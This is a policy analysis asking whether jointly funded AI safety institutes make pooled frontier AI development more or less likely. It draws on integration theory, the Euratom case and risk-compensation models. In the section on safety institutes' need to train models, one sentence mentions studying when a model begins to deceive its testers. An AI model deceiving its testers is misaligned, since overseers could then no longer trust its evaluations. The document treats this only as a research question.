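# Joint AI Safety Research Institutes: Stepping Stone to Pooled Frontier Development, or Substitute for It?

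## What joint safety institutes and joint development projects would do

A joint safety institute is a body that several states fund and govern together to research how to make advanced AI safe, without building frontier models for use. A frontier model is one of the most generally capable AI models of its time. In pooled development, several states build frontier AI in a single project, sharing money, computing power, staff and control. Governments have so far taken modest steps towards joint safety work, mainly by linking their national AI safety institutes in a network. Writers on AI policy disagree about where such steps lead. Some expect safety cooperation to build the trust and institutions that a shared development project would need. Others expect it to replace that project, while the race to build more capable systems continues and looks more responsible than it is.

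Private companies build today's frontier models, led by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the United States, with Chinese companies such as DeepSeek behind them. Most of the world's AI computing capacity is in the same two countries. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the United States has about 75 per cent of it, China 15 and the European Union 5. It also projects that the cost of the most expensive single training run (the process in which a model learns from data) will rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028. This projection assumes that costs keep growing 2.4-fold each year, as they did from 2016 to 2024, and is not based on any developer's budget. Costs on this scale are the main practical reason for states to pool their resources. They also make a safety institute much cheaper to start than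 a joint development project, since an institute can study models that others have paid to build.

### Five features of each body

Five features tell the two kinds of body apart: what it researches or builds, who pays, who governs, what access to models and computing power it needs, and who keeps the results. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, sketched one body of each kind and called them the AI Safety Project and the Frontier AI Collaborative. In October of the same year Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed the strongest form of pooling, a single international laboratory with a legal monopoly on advanced AI. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.)

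| | AI Safety Project | Frontier AI Collaborative | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research or product | Methods for testing advanced AI, making it reliable and preventing misuse | Cutting-edge AI systems, bought in or newly developed, and their distribution | The world's only advanced AI models, safe by design |
| Who pays | Members jointly | Member states, development programmes and private partners | Signatory states |
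| Who governs | Governments, possibly with companies and civil society groups | A partnership of states and companies | Signatory states, under a treaty |
| Access needed | Large computing resources, plus companies' models by agreement | Companies' technology under contract, or enough computing power to train its own | Computing power above a limit that binds everyone else |
| Who keeps the results | Everyone gets the safety findings; members may own or license commercial by-products | Members and underserved societies get access, within security limits | Signatories share the benefits; the research stays secret until vetted |

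The AI Safety Project would work much like a large physics laboratory. It would hire leading researchers, give them engineers and computing power, and obtain models from AI companies. Ho and colleagues reasoned that safety research is a public good, which everyone can use and markets therefore tend to underfund. They would let companies and civil society groups help run the project, so only its intergovernmental version is a joint safety institute in the strict sense.

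The weak point of this design is access to models. Some research, such as developing tests for dangerous capabilities, requires only sending a model questions and reading its answers. Other work, such as tracing how a model computes its answers, requires the model's weights, the learned numbers that anyone with the right hardware could copy and run. Companies have commercial reasons to refuse access, and governments have security reasons to worry about who works in the laboratory. Ho and colleagues suggested restricting membership and compartmentalizing information, and noted that research on a model's inner workings may not require the newest and most sensitive systems. They also worried that the project would draw safety researchers away from the companies building the risky systems, and proposed dual appointments to address this.

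The Frontier AI Collaborative could develop frontier systems, or it could negotiate access to a company's systems and pass them on to countries that lack them. Only the first version counts as pooled development. Ho and colleagues saw two uses for the Collaborative: spreading the benefits of AI to societies that commercial developers serve badly, and offering access to safe technology as a reward for joining an agreement on AI rules. Both uses are difficult because a general-purpose system useful enough to share is also useful to people who would misuse it.

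In a short passage of their paper on combining institutions, they wrote that a Collaborative would probably do safety research anyway and could easily take on more money and become a world-leading Safety Project. The passage does not describe a Safety Project growing into a Collaborative. That step would be harder, because a development project already has the models and computing power that safety research needs, while a safety institute would have to acquire them.

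MAGIC would combine pooled development with a ban. Signatory states would require cloud-computing companies to block any training run above a set size, and would track advanced chips and withhold them from states that stayed outside or broke the rules. Inside the laboratory, researchers would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, and try to rebuild them in a form whose safety they could prove before moving to more capable systems. If the proof failed, they would stop and wait. Hausenloy and colleagues expected members to receive scientific results first, for example in medicine, and general-purpose systems much later. They acknowledged that one secretive site may find fewer good ideas than many competing groups, and that a wide membership is hard to reconcile with tight security. They did not address whether the ban was politically feasible.

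Several other proposals would give one international laboratory the sole right to develop models whose training uses more than a set number of arithmetic operations (FLOP). *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists a version of MAGIC with a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP and a proposal by Bilge for a "Joint AI Safety Laboratory" with a threshold of 10²³ FLOP. Despite its name, Bilge's laboratory would be a form of pooled development, because it would develop the models that nobody else may develop as well as research safety.

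Countries can pool frontier development without creating a monopoly or including their rivals. Abecassis and colleagues proposed a partnership of mid-sized powers that would compete with the American and Chinese leaders. It would have a few core facilities, oversight by member states, and contributions of money, computing power, data or staff. The founders would choose whether members license the resulting models, run them centrally or release them openly. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) describes a narrower project in which the United States and its allies would carry out frontier training runs with private companies.

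On 2 December 2026 the French presidency announced, in the Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), that Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland, with the European Commission, would combine public computing capacity and private investment to create a research laboratory. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) describes it as non-profit, with €800 million in private commitments over five years. According to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*, the laboratory will work on frontier models, start in the second quarter of 2027 and have initial funding of over €1 billion. The plan comes close to pooled development, although private partners supply much of the money, and the funding is small compared with the projected cost of a single leading training run in 2028.

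The line between safety institutes and development projects is less firm than their definitions suggest. Safety researchers often need to train experimental models, and a method that makes a model more reliable may also make it more capable. For example, Hausenloy and colleagues wrote that a technique for getting the same performance from a smaller, more understandable model could, once public, make the largest models stronger. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) raises a similar concern that joint safety research could spread technology with dangerous uses. A safety institute therefore differs from a development project in its purpose and in how its models are used. A body that trains a model to study how it fails is still a safety institute, but it stops being one once it supplies that model to members for use in their ministries or industries.

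### "CERN for AI"

Public debate often uses the label "CERN for AI" for both joint safety institutes and joint development projects. CERN is the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, founded in 1954. Its member states share the cost of machines that none of them could afford alone, and each has one vote on its council. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus suggested a "CERN for AI" in 2017, and the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) has since pointed out that the phrase may mean pooling resources to train frontier models, building socially useful applications, or doing fundamental and safety research.

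A "CERN for AI" could mean a shared facility for training frontier models, by analogy with CERN's accelerators, or a body for safety research, by analogy with its open, non-commercial science. The Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024) uses the term for a megaproject that would move frontier training runs into one facility. Chatham House, the London policy institute, examined a CERN-like body for safety research, which would have its own computing facilities but would probably not control the most capable systems, and would depend on companies for information about them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) leaves the aim open, with frontier training as one option alongside general research computing and work on public goods such as clean energy.

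A comment on the LessWrong forum post *A CERN for AI is a distraction* reports that the Simon Institute, a policy organisation, found 14 prominent proposals and 3 existing projects that had used the label "CERN for AI". Some meant an institute that tests models for safety, and others meant a joint project to build them. Officials use the label even more loosely. A European Commission spokeswoman told Swissinfo that the Commission's reference to CERN was symbolic. *The European Commission is playing with words*, in Science Business, criticises the Commission's plans for lacking what made CERN succeed, including a founding treaty and purely public funding. A government's endorsement of a "CERN for AI" should therefore not count as support for either pooled development or a safety institute until the government says which it wants.

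### The two hypotheses

The stepping-stone hypothesis is that safety cooperation makes later pooled development more likely, and the substitute hypothesis is that it makes it less likely. For a given group of states, let *p₁* be the probability that they begin pooled development by some date if they found a joint safety institute, and *p₀* the probability that they do so by the same date if they do not found one. The stepping-stone hypothesis is then that *p₁* > *p₀*, and the substitute hypothesis that *p₁* < *p₀*. Only one of the two cases can be observed for any group of states.

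Written this way, each hypothesis can be true even when the outcome seems to refute it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an institute raises the chance of pooled development from 4 to 6 per cent. The stepping-stone hypothesis is then true, even though pooled development remains very unlikely. If the institute instead lowers the chance from 40 to 30 per cent, it is a substitute, even if pooled development still happens.

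The European laboratory's timing is only weak evidence that safety institutes lead to joint development. Its founders announced it about three years after governments set up the first AI safety institutes, as the stepping-stone hypothesis predicts. But Telecompaper reports that the motive is to rely less on American and Chinese providers, and European governments would have had that motive without any safety institutes. Crediting the institutes would require some evidence that they gave the laboratory staff, testing methods, or ministries that had learned to work together.

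Selection also distorts the comparison, in both directions. States that found a joint institute are likely to be on good terms already, so if they later pool development, the cause may be their good relations rather than the institute. Governments that have privately ruled out a shared laboratory may found a safety institute as a consolation. The institute will then look like a substitute for the laboratory, even though they had ruled out the laboratory before founding it.

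An institute's effect also depends on what the states would have done without it. If they would not have cooperated at all, it has little to displace, but if they would have negotiated seriously over a shared laboratory, it may use up the money, computing power and ministerial attention those talks needed. The effect can differ by type of pooling too. An institute limited to American allies, for example, might help an allied development project but make a worldwide one like MAGIC harder to reach.

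An institute may also have no effect on the chance of pooled development, because that chance depends on things the institute cannot influence, such as the military rivalry between the United States and China or the interests of the companies that own the models. Whatever its effect on later cooperation, an institute may be worth having if its research prevents accidents or gives governments reliable tests. Whether pooled development is desirable is a separate dispute. Someone who thinks pooled development is dangerous would see making it more likely as an argument against an institute.

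### What different kinds of evidence can show

Theories of international cooperation describe how one joint task might create or relieve pressure for the next. Formal models do the same using explicit assumptions about what each state wants and knows. They can help researchers identify the conditions under which an institute would help or hinder pooled development, and which facts to look for. They cannot show that those conditions hold among states competing over AI.

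Historical cases show how governments actually spent money on joint projects. Historians can use treaties, minutes and memoirs to trace whether a later project took over the people, designs or committees of an earlier one, and whether governments at the time used the earlier body as a reason to continue or an excuse to stop. However, there are few relevant cases, and joint projects that grew tend to leave fuller records than those that ended quietly, which biases the evidence toward the stepping-stone hypothesis.

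Studies of seconded officials, who work temporarily for an international body while their home government still employs them, examine one step in the mechanism. They can show whether these officials come to identify with the international body, but not whether a government then changes its policy because some of its officials have changed their outlook.

Experiments on public opinion are the best at isolating cause and effect, because researchers randomly choose who hears about a mild measure and then compare support for a stronger one between those who heard and those who didn't. But the subjects are usually members of the public answering within minutes, whereas ministers and officials would decide on a shared laboratory over years.

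Founding treaties set what a body may do and how many members must agree before it does more. A narrow mandate that can be widened only by unanimous agreement makes it hard for the body to expand. Broad powers make expansion lawful, but members can leave those powers unused.

The record of AI safety bodies since 2023 covers the right technology and many of the right states, but only a few years, during which companies and governments also changed course for many reasons unrelated to these bodies. AI policy writers look furthest ahead. Their arguments show what informed people expect an institute to lead to and why, but many of these writers also want a particular outcome, and an advocate's forecast needs support from other kinds of evidence.

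## Why limited cooperation might grow into deeper cooperation

In the 1940s and 1950s, political scientists developed the idea that governments can move from a narrow joint task to larger ones. They first proposed it as a plan for peace and then used it to explain events in Western Europe. The main argument for the stepping-stone hypothesis comes from their work, and they also raised some of the best objections to it.

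### From Mitrany to Haas

In his 1943 pamphlet *A Working Peace System*, the political scientist David Mitrany argued that countries should build international bodies around practical needs rather than an ideology. *From the Private to the Public and Back Again* (Rosenboim, 2013) describes Mitrany's admiration for the Tennessee Valley Authority, a US agency that managed a river basin crossing several state borders. In Mitrany's theory, functionalism, an organization's task determines its form.

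Schmitter's *Neo-Neo-Functionalism* (2002) sums up the sequence Mitrany expected. Experts solve a common problem across borders, the people who benefit transfer some loyalty to the new arrangement, and the next joint effort becomes easier. Eventually people's loyalty to such bodies exceeds their loyalty to national governments. *Que reste-t-il du fonctionnalisme international?*, a reassessment of Mitrany, objects that this approach treats political conflicts as if experts could settle them by discussion. A joint safety institute would face a further difficulty because its main benefit would be preventing accidents, and few members of the public would notice the accidents that did not happen or give the institute credit.

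Ernst Haas, an American political scientist, kept Mitrany's gradual approach but relied on organized interests and officials instead of the public. In *The Uniting of Europe*, Haas (1958) built his theory, neofunctionalism, on a case study of the European Coal and Steel Community (ECSC). France's foreign minister, Robert Schuman, had proposed the ECSC in May 1950 with the declared aim of making war between France and Germany "materially impossible" (Quincke, 2012, *From ECSC to ESFS*). From 1952, it put the coal and steel production of France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg under a single High Authority.

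Haas defined integration as a process in which political actors in several countries "shift their loyalties, expectations and political activities toward a new centre" (quoted in Niemann and Schmitter, *Neofunctionalism*, 2009). Leon Lindberg, the other leading early neofunctionalist, thought that only expectations and activities had to shift. A joint safety institute could meet his definition more easily, because its members would need to look to it for solutions but would not need to feel any attachment to it.

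### Three kinds of spillover

Spillover is the spread of cooperation from one task or sector to another because cooperation in the first creates pressure for it in the second. Scholars now distinguish three kinds by the source of the pressure.

In functional spillover, the pressure to extend cooperation comes from the task itself. Suppose that governments abolish tariffs on coal, but their railways still charge more to carry foreign coal than domestic coal. The common market in coal then falls short of what the governments wanted, and they must either accept the poor result or extend cooperation to transport. Haas made this argument about coal, steel and transport, and at first he thought the process was more or less automatic.

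Later neofunctionalists dropped that assumption. Niemann and Schmitter argue that functional pressure works only when decision-makers find it compelling, which is most likely when they care strongly about the original goal and cannot reach it without the further step. Their example is the European single market. Governments wanted people to move freely between member states but would not give up internal border checks without common rules at the external borders. The market project therefore led them to cooperate on visas, asylum and policing.

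Political spillover happens when people outside the joint body change what they ask of their governments. Haas concentrated on parties, trade unions and business associations. Once the ECSC made decisions that affected them, they had reason to organize at the European level, and if they gained from those decisions they would press for more. Lindberg looked at national civil servants, thousands of whom met in European working groups and grew used to seeking joint solutions. Studies of seconded officials can test whether such contact also changes their loyalties.

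In cultivated spillover, the joint body's own staff push for expansion. Haas thought that the High Authority, and later the European Commission, could broker better agreements than governments reached alone. Governments tend to settle for whatever the most reluctant of them will accept, but a mediator can assemble a package in which each government gives way on one matter and gains on another. The mediator also has a reason to want a larger programme, which brings it more staff and power.

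Events in the 1950s seemed to support Haas. In 1957 the six ECSC members signed treaties founding the European Economic Community (EEC), which would create a common market, and the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom). Yet according to Guzzetti's *A Brief History of European Union Research Policy* (1995), the ECSC had reached some of its objectives only in part and others not at all. Neofunctionalists can explain why expansion followed anyway, because they hold that disappointment with a joint task drives states to extend it. But if both success and failure can lead to expansion, they need to specify when neither does.

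### Schmitter's alternatives to spillover

Philippe Schmitter, a former student of Haas, took up that problem in *A Revised Theory of Regional Integration* (1970). He distinguished a joint body's scope, the range of issues it handles, from its authority, the extent to which it can make decisions for its members. When states review the body, scope and authority can change independently. Stumpf's *The further development of Neofunctionalism* sets out the resulting options, and the following table applies them to a joint safety institute with invented examples.

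| Outcome | Scope | Authority | Example for a joint safety institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spillover | Wider | Greater | It starts training models and can require companies to hand over theirs |
| Spill-around | Wider, through separate bodies | Unchanged | Members found another body to share computing power |
| Build-up | Unchanged | Greater | It still only tests models, but companies must submit them |
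| Retrench | Narrower | Greater | It drops most research, but its remaining tests bind members |
| Muddle-about | Wider | Less | It discusses more AI topics and decides fewer of them |
| Encapsulation | Unchanged | Unchanged | It goes on testing models, with small adjustments |
| Spill-back | Narrower | Less | Members withdraw its access to models and cut its programme |

Schmitter considers encapsulation the most likely result whenever states review a joint body. Under his "hypothesis of natural entropy", they seek the arrangement that meets their minimum common objectives, then try to protect it from further disturbance. He points to the hundreds or thousands of international organizations that provide a service but do not expand, and that leave their members' sovereignty unchanged. In his own fieldwork on regional schemes in Latin America in the 1960s, he had found little of the momentum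 that Haas saw in Europe.

Schmitter's account of satisfaction is awkward for advocates of the stepping-stone hypothesis. Governments that think they get a fair return from a joint body have no reason to change it, so it stays as it is, an outcome Schmitter calls encapsulation. Moderately dissatisfied governments press for new tasks or stronger powers, while very dissatisfied ones withdraw. A safety institute that worked smoothly and shared its findings fairly might therefore never grow. An institute often constrained by its mandate would be more likely to grow, but also more likely to collapse.

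He also lists conditions that made Western Europe unusually favourable. Its countries were democracies, their citizens could organize freely across borders, and a separate organization, NATO, handled their security. An AI safety institute among American allies would meet most of these conditions. One that included both the United States and China would not, since China is not a democracy and the two countries regard each other as security threats.

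### From model access to training runs

Haas's reasoning can be applied to AI as a chain of steps. In the first, several governments would set up a joint safety institute to test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, starting with no models or large computers of its own. Four further steps might follow, none of which a joint institute has yet taken.

The institute's first tests of frontier models would only require asking questions and reading the answers. Once testers found a worrying behaviour they could not explain without a model's weights, the governments funding the institute would have a reason to press companies on their territory for more access. The companies and their home governments would be wary of this, and could offer a more limited arrangement in which the institute's researchers run experiments on the company's own machines and the weights never leave. Much of the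 remaining work could use openly released models.

**Computing power.** An institute that obtained model weights would need computers to run them, often thousands of times with small variations. It could rent computers, but some of the largest suppliers also develop or invest in frontier models, and renting from a company whose models it was testing would compromise its independence. That is a good reason to buy hardware. Finance ministries would reply that national research computers already exist, and members might quarrel over which of them should host a new data centre.

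Model weights stolen from the institute would be as dangerous as weights stolen from the company that trained them. Members would therefore need guarded buildings, isolated networks, vetted staff, and probably common rules for secret information. Companies might insist on all this before sharing anything. Meeting these requirements could draw governments into much closer cooperation. It could equally split them, because few would let a rival's officials work beside their own companies' most valuable models. They might instead keep sensitive work at national sites and exchange only conclusions.

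A joint safety institute might move toward frontier development because some safety research requires training models. To learn when in training a model begins to deceive its testers, for example, researchers have to train models under varied conditions. Once the institute had machines, a site and staff, each extra run would cost less, and its director would have good reason to point this out. This would be cultivated spillover, in which an institution's own officials push to expand its role. But small models can answer many of these questions, and the cost of a frontier run would far exceed most research budgets. Companies would also lobby against a publicly funded competitor, and the founding treaty might let any single member block a wider mandate.

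Even after all four steps, the body would be a safety institute, since safety research gives it no reason to supply its models to members for general use. Governments would need another motive to do that, such as a wish to depend less on foreign companies. The four steps would then make it cheaper and faster, since members would already share a site, machines and an experienced team.

Completing a long series of steps can also be much less likely than completing any one of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each step has a 60 per cent chance once the previous one has happened. All four steps would then have a 0.6⁴, or about 13 per cent, chance of happening. If members who got that far chose pooled development half the time, this route would lead to it in about 6 per cent of cases. That would still be an important contribution if pooled development were otherwise very unlikely and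 the institute did not close off other routes to it.

The numbers are arbitrary, but the easier alternatives at every link are a real obstacle to deeper cooperation. Functional pressure was strong in the single market because governments saw no other way to make open borders acceptable. An AI safety institute would usually have other options. By Schmitter's reasoning, its members would choose the least demanding arrangement that met their needs, so the most likely stopping point is the first link, with experiments run on company machines.

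### High politics, bargains and Haas's retreat

Harvard's Stanley Hoffmann made the best-known objection to neofunctionalism in the mid-1960s. He distinguished low politics, such as trade and technical regulation, from high politics, such as defence and national prestige. He argued that governments can compromise over a tariff and compensate whoever loses, but when survival or standing is at stake, they prefer to keep control even if it means giving up a lot. He also expected outside pressures to divide European states, because each would respond differently. Niemann and Schmitter accept that the early theory underrated nationalism and attachment to sovereignty.

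Two French votes in the 1950s fit Hoffmann's distinction. In August 1954 the National Assembly rejected the European Defence Community, a plan for a joint army that the other five ECSC members supported. The next month France was due to ratify the convention founding CERN. According to Guzzetti, CERN's supporters in parliament played down any connection with European unification, defence or atomic bombs and presented it as a laboratory too expensive for France alone, and they won. Backers of a joint AI safety institute might find the same tactic useful, but promising that the institute will lead to nothing further makes it harder to argue for expansion later.

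Under Hoffmann's distinction between low and high politics, the AI chain would run into trouble at the secure site, if not before. Publishing a test method is close to low politics, but holding the weights of a model with military uses is high politics. Schmitter himself expects most international organizations to become encapsulated before they reach such matters. The boundary did eventually move in Europe, where states came to cooperate on asylum and policing, but that took decades. An institute founded during a fast-moving AI race might not have that long, and Schmitter warns that states react defensively when change comes faster than they can absorb it.

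In the 1990s, the American political scientist Andrew Moravcsik offered a different explanation of European integration. In his account, governments' goals come mainly from domestic economic interests. Governments then bargain, and those that need a deal most make the largest concessions. Finally, they give a common institution enough authority to hold everyone to the deal. The staff and habits of earlier institutions have comparatively little influence. Applied to AI, this account suggests that a joint safety institute would hardly change the chance of pooled development, which would come when enough governments stood to gain from it.

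Schmitter replies that the two theories nearly converge once Moravcsik admits that companies and associations organized across borders influence what governments want. Schmitter has a point, but the theories still differ in a way that historical cases can help to settle. If Haas is right, the earlier body's staff or experience should have changed what governments asked for at the next negotiation, whereas if Moravcsik is right, we should be able to explain their demands without reference to that body.

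Haas himself lost confidence in the theory. In 1958 he had predicted that a European political community would emerge before the end of the EEC's twelve-year transitional period. Instead, in the "empty chair" crisis of 1965 and 1966, the French president, Charles de Gaulle, paralysed the Community by withdrawing France from its meetings. In 1975 Haas called regional integration theory obsolescent and urged researchers to study interdependence in the wider world. After European integration revived in the mid-1980s, other scholars took up his ideas again. Niemann and Schmitter report that in his introduction to the 2004 edition of *The Uniting of Europe*, Haas described the revised tradition as "no longer obsolescent".

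The revised theory is more believable than the original but harder to test. Schmitter says that whether spillover occurs depends on more than a dozen variables. Moravcsik complained that such revisions followed events so closely that they gave researchers no clear direction, and scholars' confidence in neofunctionalism did rise and fall with the progress of European integration. The theory is therefore most useful for identifying what could push states from each step of cooperation to the next, and much less useful for estimating how far they will go.

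### Euratom

Euratom is a hard case for neofunctionalism because its founders tried to pool the development of a technology with both commercial and military uses. Nuclear power in the 1950s had a standing somewhat like that of AI today. In 1956, a committee led by the Belgian minister Paul-Henri Spaak wrote of a coming technological revolution. The six countries had already worked together in the ECSC, and many of those involved expected more from Euratom than from the common market.

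Its founding looks more like a bargain than a spillover. *The failure of Euratom*, from CVCE's online archive on European integration, explains that France cared more about Euratom than about the common market, while Germany's priorities were the reverse. In 1956 the Suez Crisis disrupted Europe's oil supplies and made both governments more flexible, so France gave ground on the common market and Germany on Euratom. The ECSC's chief economist, Pierre Uri, later described the common market as a condition of German agreement to the nuclear project. Moravcsik's account fits this exchange well. Haas's still has some support, because people who had worked in the ECSC, including Uri and its first president, Jean Monnet, helped to propose both projects.

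The members wanted incompatible things from the new body. According to CVCE's *The causes of the failure*, France hoped to share the cost of a plant for enriching uranium, which can fuel both reactors and bombs, and to keep watch on German nuclear work. Its partners mostly wanted cheap electricity. The United States then offered to sell Europe all the enriched uranium it needed, and the six dropped the joint plant. France built its own at Pierrelatte, mainly for military purposes. An outside supplier had removed the functional pressure for deeper cooperation at the first very expensive step. An AI company could have a similar effect by letting an institute run experiments on its machines.

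Euratom's resources were also much smaller than its members'. Its first five-year programme, from 1958 to 1962, had a budget of 215 million units of account (the Community's budgeting unit). Guzzetti reports that this was less than a quarter of what the members were spending separately on the same kinds of research. Euratom had to compete with national laboratories for a limited supply of nuclear scientists, many of whom saw more secure careers at home. It also took over or shared existing national research centres instead of building one large laboratory.

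De Gaulle's return to power in 1958 made matters worse. CVCE's *Les causes de l'échec de l'Euratom* records that France passed the law creating and funding its nuclear strike force in December 1960. In 1961 Étienne Hirsch, the French president of Euratom's Commission, asked for information about French installations that the treaty entitled him to inspect. De Gaulle refused on grounds of national defence and, by Hirsch's account, immediately gave instructions not to renew his term. A Gaullist, Pierre Châtenet, replaced him in January 1962. From then on, all the Council's important decisions needed unanimity. Cultivated spillover depends on an independent central staff, and France had shown that a single member could remove the head of that staff.

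The next quarrel was over money. Italy and the Benelux countries saw France and Germany building national nuclear industries and feared that their own contributions were subsidizing them. They demanded a *juste retour*, or fair return, meaning contracts and laboratories on their own territory in proportion to what they paid. This scattered Euratom's work across many sites and projects. In May 1965 ministers clashed over the Commission's request for 50 million units of account on top of the 425 million for its second five-year programme. The Commission received 5.5 million. Governments also began approving its spending month by month, which ruled out new projects.

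Euratom's own reactor design, Orgel, shows how far the project fell short. Euratom intended Orgel to be the first of a distinctively European line of reactors, and the second programme gave it 57 million units of account. When Euratom presented the design to manufacturers in 1965, they had already made their main investments elsewhere, often in American designs already on the market. The Council abandoned Orgel in 1969. Euratom's planners had hoped for about 15 million kilowatts of nuclear capacity within ten years. By 1968 the six countries had 2.2 million, and later growth came mainly through national programmes using American technology.

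High politics was only part of Euratom's trouble. Oil was cheap and plentiful in the 1960s, which made nuclear power much less urgent, so Euratom would have struggled to find customers even if its members had agreed. The common market also covered many sectors, so France could accept a loss in industry in return for a gain in agriculture, and Germany could do the opposite. Euratom covered only one sector, which left its members little to trade. A single-purpose AI safety institute would have the same problem unless governments linked it to something else they wanted, such as access to computing power.

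Euratom is also evidence against a strong version of functional spillover, in which interdependence between sectors is enough to produce further cooperation. Coal, oil and nuclear power all supply energy, and by 1958 the six countries had put them under three related bodies. If the strong version were right, a common energy policy should have followed quickly. According to Guzzetti, the first timid steps towards one came only in the 1970s.

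While the common market grew, Euratom retreated from industrial development into research. It did best in work far from any market, above all nuclear fusion, where it coordinated all its members' main laboratories from the start. In 1978 it created the Joint European Torus, a large shared fusion experiment, under a treaty power it had hardly used for years. According to EU Monitor, its research programme has recently funded work on the ageing of existing power plants and the safety of small modular reactors. Six governments founded Euratom to develop nuclear technology together, but much of its work is now research on how to make that technology safe.

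## Why limited cooperation might replace deeper cooperation

A joint safety institute substitutes for pooled development only if it weakens something that was pushing states towards pooling. Encapsulation, in which the institute keeps testing models but never grows, does not by itself change the chance of a shared frontier project. Politicians might use the institute to satisfy worried voters with little effort, and membership might make a government's race for better AI look responsible. Safety research might also encourage developers to move faster, and the institute's own staff and funders might come to oppose a larger project.

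### A cheap answer to public demand

Suppose voters in several countries want their governments to act together on AI. A shared frontier laboratory would cost billions of dollars and require each government to give up some control over a strategic technology. A safety institute costs far less, and leaders can announce one at a summit. If the announcement satisfies most of the people who wanted action, leaders lose their main political reason to go further.

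Calming public demand with a joint institute lowers the chance of pooling only if public pressure was strong enough to matter. The demand must also be vague, because an institute may satisfy people who want "international action on AI" but not those who want a shared laboratory. The calm also has to last, and after a serious accident voters would probably ask for more, perhaps using evidence from the institute's own tests. Opinion experiments can test the psychology behind this argument.

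Events in the United States in September 2026 show how this could happen. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research can catch up. Other company heads soon supported him, as Fudenberg and Koh (2026) recount in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. More than 1,300 computer scientists also urged the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. On 29 September, the president and the heads of six companies, including Google, OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the accord commits the companies to internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. It is voluntary, sets no penalties and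 does not mention the speed of AI development.

The accord shows how easily governments can respond to a demand for slower development by promising to make it safer. But the order of events does not prove that the accord weakened support for pacing, and it was an agreement with companies in one country, not a joint institute.

### Making a race look responsible

A government that helps fund a joint safety institute can cite its membership to critics who call its AI programme reckless, to allies, and to engineers deciding whether to work on the programme. If fear of criticism was restraining the government or pushing it towards a shared project, membership eases that pressure.

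This matters only if reputation is a real restraint. A government that believes its survival depends on winning will race whatever its critics say. Membership must also be easy for careful and reckless developers alike. If members had to delay a model's release after a failed test, joining would be much harder for reckless developers than for careful ones, and membership would help outsiders judge who was being careful.

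Whether an institute publishes its results matters for the same reason. Publishing bad results about its members' models would make racing look less responsible and could strengthen the case for a joint project. If the institute reported only in private, its members would get credit for taking part without being embarrassed by bad results. The White House accord is closer to private reporting because, as Gan notes, it does not require companies to publish audit results.

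### Staff and funders who prefer a narrow role

The staff of a safety institute might oppose expanding into frontier development, although Haas expected the staff of a joint body to press for a larger programme. Their work depends on companies letting them examine models, and companies would be less willing to do so if the institute became a competitor. A director might therefore sincerely promise never to build frontier models. Many safety researchers would also object in principle to making AI more capable.

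A shared development project could also threaten the institute's independence. Suppose 200 safety researchers who set their own agenda became one department of a 5,000-person laboratory. They might get more computing power but lose most of their influence. Governments with strong national AI companies may support the institute because it leaves those companies alone, and they could make their funding conditional on its continuing to do so.

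These preferences affect pooling only if staff or funders can influence the decision, as they could if ministers relied on the institute for technical advice or if its largest funders could veto a successor. The same self-interest would give staff good reason to campaign for a shared laboratory if governments planned to build it around the institute and keep the institute's director in charge. Staff would also have little to lose by campaigning if companies were already refusing them access to models.

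### Risk compensation

Risk compensation means taking more risk because a protective measure has made each unit of risky activity safer. A driver wearing a seat belt may drive a little faster. The same could happen in AI development. Suppose disaster risk equals speed times hazard, or *R* = *v* × *h*, where hazard is the risk that each unit of speed adds. Development starts at speed 1 with a hazard of 10 per cent, and joint safety research then halves the hazard.

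| Speed of development | Disaster risk before joint research (hazard 10%) | Disaster risk after joint research (hazard 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% |
| 2 | 20% | 10% |
| 3 | 30% | 15% |

Developers who stay at their original speed get the full safety gain from the research. Doubling their speed cancels the gain, and tripling it leaves them in more danger than before the research began.

How much developers speed up when safety research makes development less hazardous depends on what extra speed is worth to them. Suppose a developer working at speed *v* gains *B* ln *v* and loses *L* if there is a disaster, and that the risk of disaster is *vh*, where *h* is the hazard per unit of speed. It maximizes *B* ln *v* − *Lvh* by choosing a speed of *B*/(*Lh*), which gives a disaster risk of *B*/*L*. Halving the hazard therefore doubles the speed and leaves the risk unchanged. Safety research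 lowers the risk if the returns to speed diminish more quickly than in this formula, and raises it if they diminish more slowly. A close race tends to keep the returns high, because moving slightly faster may decide who wins.

*Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) presents an interactive model in which competing developers choose how much safety to give up for performance. Modeling Cooperation, the organisation that built the app with the political scientist Robert Trager, explains that small safety improvements may achieve nothing if developers have been holding back, because they respond by building more powerful systems. Once developers reach the point where more performance costs too much, safety improvements always reduce risk. Safety improvements can also increase overall risk in the model, but the organisation considers this "highly unlikely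 to apply in practice" because it depends on restrictive assumptions.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two rival states that each want to be first to use a powerful technology. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, which may rise over time. In every period, a state can wait or use any version of the technology up to its current level. Below level 3, the most powerful version it can build gives it the best chance of winning but also the highest chance of disaster. A state that reaches level 3 can use the technology safely. The winner receives 0 and the loser receives −*e*, where *e* is a measure of enmity between 0 and 1. A disaster gives both states −1, so each would rather lose than cause one.

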